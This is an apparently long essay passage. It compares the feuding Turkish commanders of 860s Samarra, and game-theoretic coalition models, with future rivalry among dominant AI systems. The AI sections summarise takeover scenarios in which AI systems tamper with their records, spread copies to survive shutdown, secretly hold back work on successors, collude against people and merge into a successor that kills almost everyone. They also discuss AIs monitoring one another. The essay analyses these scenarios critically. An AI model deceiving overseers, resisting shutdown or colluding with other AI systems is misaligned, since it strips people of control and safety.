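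That split began with Baghir, the officer who had joined the attack on al-Mutawakkil. He received higher pay and several estates afterwards, and a local landowner near Kufa paid two thousand dinars a year for the right to collect the taxes on some of them. A man named Ibn Marimmah attacked one of Baghir's agents there, was imprisoned, escaped and came to Samarra, where his friend Dulayl, the secretary of Bugha the Younger, protected him. At the end of January 865 Baghir arrived drunk at Bugha's house, waited for him to come out of the bath and demanded Dulayl's life. Bugha replied that he would not have protected even his own son from Baghir, but that the affairs of the caliphate were in Dulayl's hands. He asked Baghir to wait until he had found a replacement, and then pretended to appoint one.

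Meanwhile, al-Musta'in had taken a liking to Baghir. He asked what duties Itakh, the general who died in prison in 849, had held, and said they should go to Baghir. Dulayl warned Bugha that once he lost his duties, his enemies would have nothing left to do but kill him. Bugha confronted Wasif, who said he had known nothing of the caliph's wishes, and the two agreed to get Baghir out of the palace. They spread rumours that Baghir was about to receive a larger command and take their places.

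Baghir grew suspicious and called together the men who had sworn to follow him in killing al-Mutawakkil. They said they were still bound by that oath. He proposed to kill al-Musta'in, Bugha and Wasif and choose another caliph from the family. His group would then have the power of the two commanders, who had left them with nothing. But Baghir's former wife told Bugha and the caliph's mother about the plot. Al-Musta'in summoned Bugha and Wasif and complained that he had never asked them to make him caliph, and now they wanted to kill him. They swore they knew nothing about it. The next day they locked Baghir in a bathhouse. When the Turks heard, they looted the government stables and rode armed to the palace, and Wasif's nephew and some men with axes killed Baghir. The caliph and the two commanders fled down the river to Baghdad, and the civil war followed.

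Baghir's friends felt bound by the oath among al-Mutawakkil's killers, but it did not protect him from Bugha, who had let the murderers into the palace in 861, or from Wasif, who had sent five of his sons to take part. The commanders were fighting over a tax agent's injury, a secretary and a set of palace duties, not to avenge al-Mutawakkil. A poet of the time wondered how a person like Ibn Marimmah could have started a war.

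### Pardons, safe-conducts and a wedding

Al-Musta'in gave up the caliphate in January 866 in return for an estate, a home in Medina and the right to travel between there and Mecca. He insisted that al-Mu'tazz approve the terms in his own handwriting. When Muhammad b. 'Abdallah offered to read the guarantee aloud, al-Musta'in told him not to bother. He said that the other side knew God no better than Muhammad did, and that they could both see what had come of Muhammad's own assurances. According to al-Tabari, Muhammad did not reply. Guards took al-Musta'in to Wasit instead of Medina, and al-Mu'tazz had him killed that October. By one account, al-Mu'tazz was playing chess when al-Musta'in's head arrived, and he finished the game before looking at it.

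Wasif and Bugha did better with their pardons, for a time. After the civil war, al-Mu'tazz ordered their names removed from the army's registers, and an officer in Baghdad promised to kill them. Relatives of the caliph obtained written pardons for both men. Later, the Turks at Samarra asked al-Mu'tazz to recall the two, whom they called "our elders and our chiefs". Bayakbak brought the invitation with about three hundred men. Muhammad b. 'Abdallah also received a letter telling him to detain them, though al-Tabari's wording leaves it unclear whether al-Mu'tazz or Bayakbak sent it. Wasif and Bugha left Baghdad with some four hundred horsemen through an unwatched gate, and they regained their old ranks in November.

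Al-Musta'in died that autumn, while Wasif and Bugha returned to office. Wasif and Bugha still had armed followers and friends in Samarra who would have made trouble if al-Mu'tazz had broken his word to them, and al-Musta'in had no such support. The written guarantees can hardly explain the difference, since al-Musta'in's was more solemn than theirs and judges and jurists had witnessed his surrender.

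Al-Muhtadi issued Salih a safe-conduct on 13 January 870, but Salih stayed in hiding. He was right to be careful, since Musa's side began threatening Salih's followers the next day. On the Monday the caliph ordered Musa and other commanders to march against a rebel in the north, but by Wednesday, al-Tabari records, they had agreed to stay because they feared what Salih might do while they were away. Musa and Bayakbak had asked for the safe-conduct less than a week earlier.

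The most practical agreement of the period was between the Turks and the Maghariba. In July 866 the Maghariba drove the Turks out of the palace, complaining, "Every day you kill one caliph, depose another and kill a wazir." A former chief judge, Ja'far b. 'Abd al-Wahid, arranged a truce. Neither group would start anything, and wherever a man from one was on duty, a man from the other would stand beside him, so that each side would notice if the other prepared an attack. The truce lasted only a while. The Turks heard that the Maghariba were gathering around their two leaders and decided that nobody would object if they killed only those two. Someone told Bayakbak which house the leaders were visiting, and the Turks killed them there. The paired guards could warn of an attack, but nobody could punish Bayakbak afterwards. Al-Mu'tazz wanted to execute the owner of the house but eventually settled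 for exiling him to Baghdad.

Marriage was the closest thing the commanders had to a real guarantee, because it gave two families common descendants. Saliba writes in the foreword to his translation that Wasif and Bugha strengthened their alliance by marrying Bugha's daughter, Jum'ah, to Wasif's son, Salih. The two men may well have planned the match together, but al-Tabari dates the wedding to November 868, a year after soldiers had killed Wasif. While Bugha was busy with the wedding, al-Mu'tazz rode out at night to join Bayakbak, who had quarrelled with Bugha while they were drinking and was hiding from him.

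Bugha left Samarra with about five hundred pages and a similar number of relatives, followers and officers. He had plenty of money but no tents, and it was cold. When his men began to complain, he slipped away by boat with two servants and no weapon. A guard caught him in a garden in Samarra, and Bugha asked to be taken to the house of Salih, his new son-in-law. The guard went to the caliph instead, then came back, killed Bugha and took his head. In one version, Bugha had been planning to join Salih and attack al-Mu'tazz. The marriage had given him somewhere to go, but he was killed before he could find out whether Salih would take him in.

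Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) analyses a similar problem, in which supporters have to trust a new leader to reward them once he is in power. Myerson argues that a leader can recruit more support if his followers form a court that could bring him down for cheating any one of them. The commanders at Samarra could likewise bring down a caliph together, but they seldom helped a colleague in danger, partly because his death left offices for the others. After soldiers killed Utamish in June 863, Wasif received al-Ahwaz and Bugha received Palestine.

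### Why three may hold together and two may not

Rivals who cannot make binding promises may still stay together because each fears what would follow a betrayal. *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007; journal version 2008) models this idea mathematically. Each person has a certain amount of power. Any part of the group with more than half of its total power can expel the rest, who then lose everything. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power. A group lasts only if no part of it is both strong enough to expel the others and able to last by itself.

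Suppose three commanders have strengths of 3, 4 and 5. Winning takes more than half the total of 12, so no commander can win alone, but any two can expel the third. If the two strongest expel the weakest, the strongest then has 5 of the remaining 9 and expels the other. The second-strongest foresees this, so he refuses to take part. The weaker man in any other pair refuses for the same reason. All three stay, although none of them trusts the others.

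Small changes can upset this balance:

| Strengths | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4 (the 5 has died) | The 4 removes the 3 |
| 3, 4, 8 (the strongest has gained followers) | The 8 removes both of the others |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 (a newcomer has arrived) | The 2, 3 and 4 remove the 5 |

The last outcome is the least obvious. The men with 2, 3 and 4 points hold 9 of the 14 between them, and they can last as a group for the same reason as the original three. They could have expelled someone else, but each of them gets a larger share if the strongest man goes. An earlier version of the paper, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), also sets out conditions under which the most powerful people end up outside the ruling group. It concludes that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two. If all the members are almost equally strong, the sizes that last under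 majority rule are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

The model helps explain some of what happened at Samarra. Three commanders, Bugha the Elder, Bugha the Younger and Utamish, chose the caliph in June 862. Bugha the Elder died that August, and within ten months Bugha the Younger had helped stir up the soldiers who killed Utamish. In 869 Salih shared power with Bayakbak and Musa's brother Muhammad, until Musa arrived as a fourth and the others turned on Salih. The model also helps explain the warning of Bugha the Elder, who wanted a caliph the commanders would fear. A strong caliph would have been one more member each commander had to take into account.

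But the longest alliance of the decade was between two people, and in the model a pair can last only if they are exactly equal. Wasif and Bugha the Younger worked together from 863 until Wasif's death in October 867, through the killing of Baghir, the civil war, their disgrace and their return. This could be because the two never ruled alone and each needed the other against Baghir, the army at Samarra and then al-Mu'tazz, which is probably true. But if outside threats count, somebody has to decide who is a member, and choosing the members and their strengths afterwards can make the model fit almost any sequence of killings.

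The model omits much that mattered in the 860s. It assumes that each member's power is fixed and known to everyone, whereas most of Salih's men deserted him in a single day. It also has no soldiers with wishes of their own, no false rumours, and no caliph who can strengthen one commander by giving him another's duties. Its members foresee everything, so they carry out any purge at the start and the survivors then stay together. At Samarra the killings went on for years because deaths, promotions and desertions kept changing who was strong.

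### The caliphs, the money and the households

There is good evidence that the caliphs set the commanders against one another. When Wasif, Bugha and Muhammad b. 'Abdallah pressed al-Musta'in to abdicate, Wasif accused him of ordering them to kill Baghir, urging them to kill Utamish, and calling Muhammad unreliable. Muhammad added that al-Musta'in had told him nothing would go right until they were rid of Wasif and Bugha. The three men wanted the caliph to feel guilty, so they may have exaggerated. But their story fits what other caliphs did. Al-Mu'tazz used Bayakbak against Bugha, and al-Muhtadi tried to use him against Musa.

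*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups and the break-up of a ruler's supporting coalition among the internal dangers to non-democratic regimes. At Samarra the caliph had reason to hope for a break-up, because commanders who agreed could depose him whenever they liked. But Baghir and Bugha were already quarrelling when al-Musta'in took an interest in Baghir, and a few remarks from the caliph could not have made friends kill each other. The intrigues explain the timing of several killings much better than they explain why the commanders were so ready to believe the worst of one another.

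Shortage of money clearly led to Wasif's death and helped turn the soldiers against al-Mu'tazz. It also contributed to Utamish's death, though that dispute was about who got the money. Al-Tabari writes that Utamish, along with the caliph's mother and a palace servant, took whatever reached the treasury, while the soldiers went short and Wasif and Bugha had no say in the government. Baghir, however, was richer than ever when he planned to kill his superiors. The killing at court also stopped after 870, even though the empire then lost Egypt, Syria and Khurasan. Falling revenue made quarrels harder to settle, because nobody could buy off one man without taking from another, but commanders could also kill one another over a growing income.

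A commander's personal household gave him the means to fight. His pages, freedmen and secretaries lived on his money and could expect to lose their places if he fell, so they had reason to defend him and to encourage his suspicions. Salih's relatives and freedmen were still calling men to arms for him in January 870, while he was in hiding. But these households protected their masters badly, and could start fights they were too weak to win. Bugha's men grumbled about the cold until he abandoned them, and one of Salih's own freedmen led the party that caught him.

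The commanders also had no accepted way of deciding who succeeded to an office. Musa inherited his father's duties, but Salih did not. The terms the soldiers accepted in January 870 would have given both sons their fathers' ranks, which suggests that people were starting to see rank as hereditary. Baghir's case shows how badly the commanders needed a rule. Al-Musta'in asked about Itakh's duties fifteen years after Itakh's death, and the answer threatened two of the most powerful men in the empire.

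### Rome and Egypt

Slavery is evidently not needed to make an army murder its ruler, since Roman soldiers also killed their rulers and most of them were free men. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Were Roman Emperors More Likely to Be Assassinated During Droughts* puts the share of emperors killed by their subjects at one-fifth. At Samarra it was four of the five caliphs who reigned between 847 and 870, so the Abbasid court was much more dangerous in those years.

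Rome also offers better evidence about shortages than Samarra does. Christian and Elbourne (2018), in *Shocks to military support and subsequent assassinations in Ancient Rome*, found that lower rainfall in the north-eastern part of the empire predicted more assassinations of emperors. They suggest that troops who depended on local food went hungry after a dry season and mutinied, which left the emperor with less support. According to Live Science's *The Weird Reason Roman Emperors Were Assassinated*, Christian compared records of mutinies and murders with rainfall figures from thousands of ancient tree rings from France and Germany, near where Rome stationed its frontier armies.

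At Samarra the civil war ruined farmland and the lost taxes then caused riots, so it is hard to tell how far the shortage was a cause of the violence rather than a result of it. The link between dry weather and murdered emperors avoids this problem because violence does not affect rainfall. That link makes the shortage explanation more believable in general, and the explanation fits the deaths of Wasif and al-Mu'tazz, which followed demands for pay.

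The Roman study is less useful for understanding cohesion because it counts emperors' deaths, not killings among generals. Hunger may also unite soldiers if they can blame an enemy for it. When Muhammad b. 'Abdallah stopped food from going upriver to Samarra in 865, the Turks there stayed united and marched on Baghdad.

Egypt is stronger evidence against blaming slave armies, because it had slave soldiers, commanders with personal followings and a weak rule of succession, yet its government lasted 267 years. In 1250 slave soldiers (*mamluks*) of the late sultan al-Salih Ayyub killed his son and heir, and within months one of them, Aybak, was sultan. Mamluks and their descendants ruled Egypt and Syria until the Ottomans conquered them in 1517. There were about fifty reigns, which lasted a little over five years on average. Commanders kept large households of their own slaves, fought in the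 streets of Cairo and murdered several sultans. From the late fourteenth century a sultan's son usually held the throne only until the strongest commander was ready to take it.

Much of the difference may come from Egypt's wealth. The Nile valley was easier to tax than distant provinces, and the sultans could usually buy new recruits. They also faced the Mongols early on, which gave the commanders a reason to accept a strong leader.

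But a commander in Cairo could also win outright. In 1260 Baybars and his friends murdered the sultan Qutuz on the way home from a victory over the Mongols. According to the chroniclers, a senior officer asked who had killed Qutuz and told Baybars to take the throne. The next year Baybars installed an Abbasid refugee as caliph and gave him almost no part in the government. As sultan, the commander with the most soldiers also handed out land, offices and pay, and other commanders had to deal with him. Defeated rivals often went to prison in Alexandria or into exile, and some later returned to office.

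No commander at Samarra could end a quarrel this way. However many rivals Bugha or Salih outlived, he still needed an Abbasid caliph above him. The caliph could give the commander's duties to someone else, and he was safer when the generals were at odds.

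## The argument from Samarra to a world dominated by AI

The commanders of Samarra could remove any caliph, yet most of them died at the hands of soldiers, colleagues or the caliphs they had installed. Powerful AI systems might one day hold a similar position. Under AI dominance, AI systems and not people would decide who or what controls the main institutions, and nothing guarantees that those systems would get along any better than Wasif, Baghir and Salih did. An argument from Samarra to that situation needs three premises:

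1. AI systems could come to control what human institutions depend on, while people keep the titles.
2. What divided the commanders would also divide those systems.
3. Such divisions would lead to open conflict.

Nobody seems to have published this argument about Samarra. Writers on AI have used similar historical cases, mostly to show how servants or small groups of outsiders can take power, and only sometimes to ask what happens afterwards.

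### Slave soldiers and conquistadors

The closest thing to this argument is Reed and Khan's *al-Mamluk Takeover* (2025), a half-joking essay on the slave soldiers who seized Egypt in 1250. The essay treats the soldiers' training as an early attempt at alignment, the AI researchers' word for making a system pursue the goals its makers intend. As further safeguards, a mamluk's land went back to the state when he died, and his sons, who were born free Muslims, could not become mamluks. But when a new sultan, Turanshah, threatened to purge the senior mamluks, they killed him, much as the commanders at Samarra killed al-Mutawakkil after he moved against their estates. The essay credits the Abbasids with starting this kind of army, then turns to Cairo without discussing the decade at Samarra when such an army first escaped its rulers' control.

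They also think the takeover turned out well for Egypt, and quote the historian Ibn Khaldun, who thanked God for sending Turkish slaves to rescue Islam. Ibn Khaldun was not a neutral witness, because he owed his judgeship in Cairo to a mamluk sultan.

One reader responded to the essay by citing Peter Turchin, who looks for recurring patterns in history and thinks that states tend to break down when too many people compete for too few elite positions. Egypt avoided this problem because the number of mamluks depended on how many slaves the rulers bought, and the regime survived even the Black Death. The reader expected AI rulers to avoid it too. Samarra, unlike Egypt, had the problem Turchin describes, since the soldiers' children crowded the pay register and Musa and Salih both had claims to their fathers' ranks.

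*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a long catalogue of historical analogies for the dangers of superhuman AI, includes ten cases of hired power turning on an employer. They range from the Praetorian Guard, which auctioned the Roman throne, to Microsoft, which licensed an operating system to IBM and came to control the standard for personal computers. The catalogue omits Samarra and mostly omits the later quarrels among the victors.

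Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that AI systems could take over the world while competing fiercely with one another. A central part of the argument is that all three conquerors succeeded despite quarrels with their own side. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about five hundred men and no legal authority. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice that size to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his own army. Francisco Pizarro entered Peru with 168 soldiers and later fought his fellow conquerors. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, took Malacca against a rival's orders.

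Unlike the commanders at Samarra, the conquistadors had a king at home who could send out governors and execute rebels, and the Spanish crown did eventually impose order on Peru. The commanders had only the caliph above them, and they could kill him.

### Who would have the power and who the titles

*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, by the AI safety researcher Christiano (2023), describes a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most code, make most trades and would fight any war. Few people understand these activities, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring, including ordinary police work. People could still hold every office in such a world. Christiano thinks that even in a good future there comes a point when AI systems acting together could take over, but people have made sure beforehand that the systems would not try.

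The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines this in more detail. In it, three American companies and a Chinese one race to build the most capable AI. The Chinese company's staff are formally in charge of their system, Deep-1, but Deep-1 handles security, writes the training code and decides which experiments to run. In the United States, the president orders two rival systems, Agent-4 and Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment, that is, for goals that conflict with what their makers intended. Agent-4 tampers with its records, and the experts cannot tell for certain which system to believe. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway. At this point the president is in roughly the position of al-Mutawakkil in 849, who depended on generals he could not fully control but could still destroy one of them, Itakh.

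The story is fiction, and shows only what some well-informed people find plausible. AI systems would also have to control more than the commanders did. The commanders needed only the strongest army near the palace, whereas a modern government depends on power grids, banks, courts, police forces and much else. People would have to hand over many of these before AI systems were dominant. They might well do so, because each step would save money or give an advantage over a rival, and no single step would look like giving up control. The caliphs likewise gave Ashnas and Itakh one province or office at a time.

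### How far the likeness goes

Whether AI systems would divide as the commanders did depends on how many of the commanders' problems they would share.

Samarra's competition for resources carries over well to a world dominated by AI. The soldiers fought for wages that arrived late or not at all. AI systems draw no wages, but they need chips and electricity, and a chip running one system is not available to another. In the AI Futures Project's story, the president uses emergency powers to sell most of one company's computing capacity to its rival, much as al-Mutawakkil tried to give Wasif's estates to al-Fath. Angry crowds of unpaid men probably have no counterpart among AI systems. Without such crowds, Wasif would have survived 867 and al-Mu'tazz might have kept his throne.

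Just as the commanders needed an Abbasid, AI systems would need people with legal authority for as long as banks, judges and armies act only on a person's orders. Kokotajlo suggests that the decisive struggle might be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and that the advisers might end up as the real rulers. A figurehead can be dangerous to those who rule through him. Pizarro ruled through an Inca emperor, Manco, who escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But AI systems may not always need figureheads. The mamluks put a ten-year-old prince of the old dynasty on the throne and dispensed with him within a few years. There is also no reason for all the AI systems to share one figurehead. Each might have its own government or company, as the two armies each had their own caliph in 865, when having separate figureheads made the conflict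 worse.

Deaths repeatedly upset the balance among the commanders. AI systems do not age, but companies replace them, perhaps much more often than generals died. A new version may have different goals, so a system that foresees its replacement has a reason to act while it still can, as one commander did when he heard that the caliph was about to reassign his duties. But a system that could shape its successors' goals would have a more reliable heir than Wasif had in Salih. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4's main aim is to make its successors loyal to itself, until it has to plan its escape.

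The greatest difference from Samarra is that AI systems can be copied. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how AI could defeat humanity, estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. At Samarra, a commander's followers had their own fears and families, and most of Salih's men deserted him in a day. Copies of one AI system might never desert like that, but only if they all pursue the same outcome in the world. If each copy aims for a high score for itself, their goals conflict, like those of brothers who all want the same throne.

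Copies also make an AI system hard to shut down. Itakh lost his power when he was imprisoned in Baghdad. But by the time the president shuts down Agent-4 in the story, it has let Chinese hackers steal a copy, and it later spreads others around the world. Shutting down all but one copy may only give the remaining one a reason to retaliate.

Finally, the commanders lived on taxes from land that peasants farmed. They damaged this farmland badly in 865, but they still needed the peasants, which put some limit on how harshly they could treat them. AI systems would at first depend on people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. If robots took over that work, people would lose this kind of protection, which the peasants of Iraq always had.

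These comparisons support a limited version of the premise. Rival AI systems could quarrel over resources, positions of power and what happens when one of them is replaced. They would be much less likely to face trouble from hungry soldiers or disappointed sons, and each faction could be far more united than any commander's household.

### From division to open conflict

Rival AI systems might cooperate against humans. Christiano compares them to people deciding whether to join a revolt. While humans are clearly in control, each system behaves well because the others would help stop it if it didn't. But if each expects the rest to join a takeover, each has a reason to take part, even if they share no other goal. A war, or open misbehavior by a few systems, could quickly move the world from the first situation to the second. Al-Mutawakkil's killers faced a similar problem in 861, and would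 not rely on Wasif until he promised to send his sons. They killed the caliph together and turned on one another only later. The same order of events would be bad for people, because the AI systems would not start fighting each other until the takeover was complete.

Matthew Barnett, who applies economics to questions about AI, expects conflict among AI systems, with people on various sides, rather than a single war between machines and humanity. But he thinks that agents with different values usually do better by trading and obeying laws than by fighting, and that wars break out when the institutions that keep the peace fail. The commanders at Samarra had estates and incomes, and good reason to want secure property, but they still killed one another. Barnett could fairly answer that Samarra had no institution strong enough to protect a general's property, so the case supports his view of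 what causes wars. It gives less support to the idea that such institutions appear just because everyone would benefit from them.

Rival AI systems might also combine. In the AI Futures Project's story, Deep-1 and Agent-4 distrust each other, so they merge into a single entity made of hundreds of thousands of copies of both. The commanders at Samarra had no stronger way to bind themselves to each other than marriage. Karnofsky saw no clear answer to why AI systems should side with one another at all, but he thought the chance was at least reasonably high if similar methods had produced them all, since they might then be more like one another than like people. Some evidence already suggests that AI systems might side with one another, such as the experiments reported in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), though whether rival systems could keep agreements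 is a large, separate question.

The premise of open conflict is therefore the least secure of the three. Samarra shows that division can lead to killing even when everyone stands to lose from it, but the commanders could not copy themselves, merge or inspect one another's intentions, as AIs might.

### Could people regain control?

Even if all three premises are true, people could draw different conclusions from them. The most hopeful is that humans could use divisions among AI systems to recover control, an idea that *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes in order to dispute. AI systems that do not share humanity's goals probably do not share one another's either, so people might set them to watch each other and reward each one for exposing the others. A system that came close to taking over would then face all the others, which would have as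 much to lose from its victory as people would. Governments afraid of coups use a similar method when they set up several security services to spy on one another.

Caliphs sometimes succeeded this way, as al-Mutawakkil did against Itakh. In the AI Futures Project's story, Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as a danger.

But al-Musta'in, al-Mu'tazz and al-Muhtadi all tried to use one commander against another, and all three lost their thrones and their lives. Wasif reproached al-Musta'in with such intrigues while pressing him to abdicate, and Turkish soldiers killed al-Muhtadi soon after he tried to turn Bayakbak against Musa. Al-Muwaffaq recovered power for the dynasty by uniting the army under himself, which he could do because he had already led it in war. It is hard to say what would give a human government comparable standing among AI systems that think faster than its officials and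 do most of its monitoring.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler in Mexico or Peru played the Spaniards off against each other and came out on top. He answers that the Spaniards were better at strategy and diplomacy, and presumably "united in the ways that mattered". Saying they were united explains little, because the only sign of that unity is that they won. His question is still a good one. To play rivals off against each other, the weaker side has to know which quarrels are serious, whom to approach and which promises to believe, and it usually knows less about these things than the rivals do.

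### Would only the rulers change?

A gloomier conclusion is that the divisions would only determine which AI rules, and that people would suffer from the contest. Samarra strongly supports this. The Turks went on choosing caliphs whichever commander was dominant, while villagers, shopkeepers and the people of Basra suffered from the quarrels. Cortés's local allies supplied most of his army in 1521, and by Kokotajlo's account the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and took over the whole region. A war between AI systems might benefit some people without giving them any say in what came next, just as wars between humans sometimes benefit wild animals.

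Barnett's argument about law is the most serious reply. Today's strongest AI system can expect newer ones to overtake it, so it has an interest in rules that protect the property of those who have fallen behind. Those rules could also protect people. Similarly, people over eighty could do little to stop a society from seizing their savings, but societies do not usually do this, partly because everyone else hopes to be old one day. If Barnett is right, people might live comfortably under rival AI systems even if those systems did not care about them.

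This depends on the strong including the weak in their rules, which they have often failed to do. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how European states divided Africa among themselves by negotiation, with little regard for the people who lived there. Though rivals, these states could respect one another's claims while taking everyone else's land. Barnett says he would be very worried by a large war between AI systems. So people could suffer whether the AI systems fought or kept the peace, though a quarrel might give each side a reason to compete for human support. The rank and file won promises of regular pay this way in January 870, but the promises did not hold for long.

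### Would any AI order last?

The most cautious conclusion is that nobody should assume an AI order would last. It requires much less than the other two, only that the power to remove rulers does not by itself bring the ability to settle disputes. One can accept it without believing that AI systems will fight. The commanders had that power, a common background, common enemies and a great deal to lose, and they still killed one another. Anyone who says that AI systems would obviously cooperate once in charge because fighting would be wasteful has to explain why the waste did not deter Bugha or Baghir.

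The main difficulty is that an order can survive the fall of everyone who leads it. The Turkish army kept its hold on the court throughout the anarchy. Reed and Khan argue that the rapid turnover of sultans in Egypt even helped the regime, by preventing any one family from taking it over. The Ottomans eventually destroyed that regime from outside, but an AI order that covered the whole world would have no outside power to destroy it. Individual AI systems might rise and fall every few years while people never regained power.

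Turchin's point about numbers makes this more worrying. The mamluks controlled the purchase and training of new mamluks, and AI systems that controlled the training of new AI systems could likewise limit how many rivals they faced. Samarra is therefore a reason to doubt that a particular set of AI rulers would last, but it gives little reason to expect that people would replace them.

### What one chosen case can show

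The single case of Samarra is enough to refute the claim that those who dominate will always settle their differences peacefully. It can also suggest what to look for, such as an officeholder who gains when his protectors quarrel, or a sudden shift in who has the most followers.

Samarra cannot show how often armed servants turn on their rulers. People remember it because it was violent, and a writer who wanted to show that armed servants can rule for centuries would choose Egypt instead. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* has the same weakness on a larger scale, since its cases of hired power were all chosen because the hired side turned on its employer or got the better of it. By contrast, the popes have employed Swiss guards since 1506 without losing Rome to them.

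Kokotajlo tried to meet this objection. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be a similar conqueror from the same time and region, and then found Afonso, whom he had never heard of. That is better than collecting examples that fit, though he was still looking for successes. He also admits that he is not a historian, and he changed his mind twice about how much disease and disorder contributed to the conquests, returning to his original view after reading three long histories.

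A fairer test would include every army or guard that gained the power to remove its ruler, regardless of how long it held together, and compare those whose members killed one another with those whose members did not. Even then, every case would involve humans, who grow old, need to eat and cannot be in two places at once.

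## Whether AI systems could keep agreements that the commanders broke

Unlike Wasif and Bugha, AI systems might eventually be able to inspect each other's minds to see whether a promise is sincere, and to merge into one system that wants what both had wanted. If so, they could avoid most of what went wrong between the commanders, and Samarra would be a poor guide to AI dominance. The comparison is much stronger if AI systems take power before they can do these things.

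### Merging instead of trading

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008), a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, suggested that AI systems could cooperate by merging. Two companies that trade have to haggle, enforce contracts and put up with each other's secrets. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems, but the people who run the merged company still have interests of their own. Dai argued that two AI systems could avoid that drawback by building a third system to pursue a mixture of their goals, then giving it everything they owned. Each would have to check the new system only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing system is running. Dai concluded that a whole society of AI systems might merge into one.

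If U₁ measures how well an outcome serves the first system's goals, and U₂ does the same for the second, their successor would maximise

*w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two have agreed on. A lot depends on this weight. Suppose *w* is 0.6 and each system values its hundredth data centre as much as its first. The successor then does best by devoting every data centre to the first system's goals, and the second gets nothing. If the value of extra data centres falls as their number grows, the successor will usually split them (60 to 40, if value rises with the logarithm of the number). Systems that always want more would therefore need to agree on fixed shares as well as a weight.

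Merging would have removed the fear that started the civil war of 865, since the commanders would no longer have been separate rivals. Bugha and Wasif turned on Baghir because the caliph was about to give him duties that would have made him stronger than they were.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai argued that AI systems that can merge do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This weakens the economist Robin Hanson's hope that robots would keep the peace with the same laws that protected human property, so that people could live like pensioners in a well-run foreign country. Dai also argued that a corrigible system, meaning one that people can shut down or change, could hardly merge with one that is not. Dai saw this as a handicap for safe systems, because they would miss out on useful alliances. The same difficulty could also protect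 people, since a system has little reason to trust a bargain with a partner whose goals someone else can rewrite.

### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, imagines such a merger. In one of its two endings, two misaligned systems, the American Agent-5 and the Chinese DeepCent-2, agree in 2028 to support each other against people. Each tells its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and the governments put AI in charge of their arms factories. The next year the two countries make peace and agree to replace both systems with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. This successor, which people think will serve both nations, is a compromise between the two AI systems, and it kills almost everyone in 2030.

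The replacement happens in stages, so neither system has to trust the other. A side that breaks the deal when the work is 30 per cent complete has to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that already run the new system, as well as all of its rival's machines. If each side began with 100 units of strength, the side that broke the deal would have 70 against 130. If it broke the deal at the start, it would have 100 against 100, so the treaty would add nothing to whatever had kept the peace before.

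Staged replacement gives less protection if the two sides are unequal. Suppose one has 200 units and the other 100. The stronger side would have the advantage if it broke the deal before a quarter of the replacement was complete, at which point it would have 150 units against 150. In the scenario, the Chinese system is about three months behind and only mildly superhuman in early 2028, while Agent-5 is far beyond any human genius by the middle of that year. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen finds their cooperation implausible, partly because of this imbalance. A deal is still possible, since China's weapons would make a war damaging even for the winner, and the stronger system could insist on a larger weight in the successor's goals. But a system whose lead is growing can expect better terms if it waits.

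An exchange in stages might have saved the caliph al-Musta'in. He abdicated in 866 in return for promises, and when al-Mu'tazz broke them, al-Musta'in had nothing left to withhold. If he had kept control of Baghdad's garrison until he reached Medina, al-Mu'tazz would have had more reason to let him get there safely.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's later story about competing AI systems imagines Consensus-1 using robots to enforce the treaty and everyone's property rights, so that the original systems could go on existing separately. At Samarra, a force like this could have punished Bayakbak when his men killed the two leaders of the Maghariba during a truce. But whoever commanded the force would also have been the real ruler, so the outcome under Consensus-1 would depend on who designed it.

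### Checking the other side's goals

All these schemes require each side to verify what the new system will do. *AI 2027* concedes that nobody could do this today, but assumes that advanced systems will learn how, because a system that can pass its goals on to a successor can also make one obey a treaty.

A lot depends on that assumption. Earlier in the same scenario, Agent-4 has conflicting drives and cannot tell which are its real goals. It mostly avoids the question by designing Agent-5 to keep Agent-4 safe and powerful. Two systems that unsure of their own goals would hardly know what to write into a treaty. Gatlen also suggests that an AI may fear that its successor will have different values, and might secretly hold back work on it. It would have more reason to worry about a successor that a rival had helped to design.

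*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* also relies on a joint successor, but acknowledges in a footnote that each system might try to sabotage the successor in its own favour. The essay suggests that a cryptographic method might let the parties approve the successor only if it had the agreed goals. The systems might also hide copies of themselves. According to *AI 2027*, once most of a country's machines ran the new system, they would hunt down the hidden copies. That is plausible late in the process but would help little at the start.

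Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt one combined goal if a trusted third party checked that each had really done so. When only two such groups are left, no third party remains. The commanders at Samarra had a third party, the caliph, but he was safer when they quarrelled.

Being able to inspect one another's intentions would have prevented some of the trouble at Samarra. If al-Muhtadi was not really stalling on Salih's behalf in December 869, Musa's men could have seen that and left him where he was. But Baghir really was planning to kill Bugha and Wasif, and detecting a real threat only helps its targets strike sooner.

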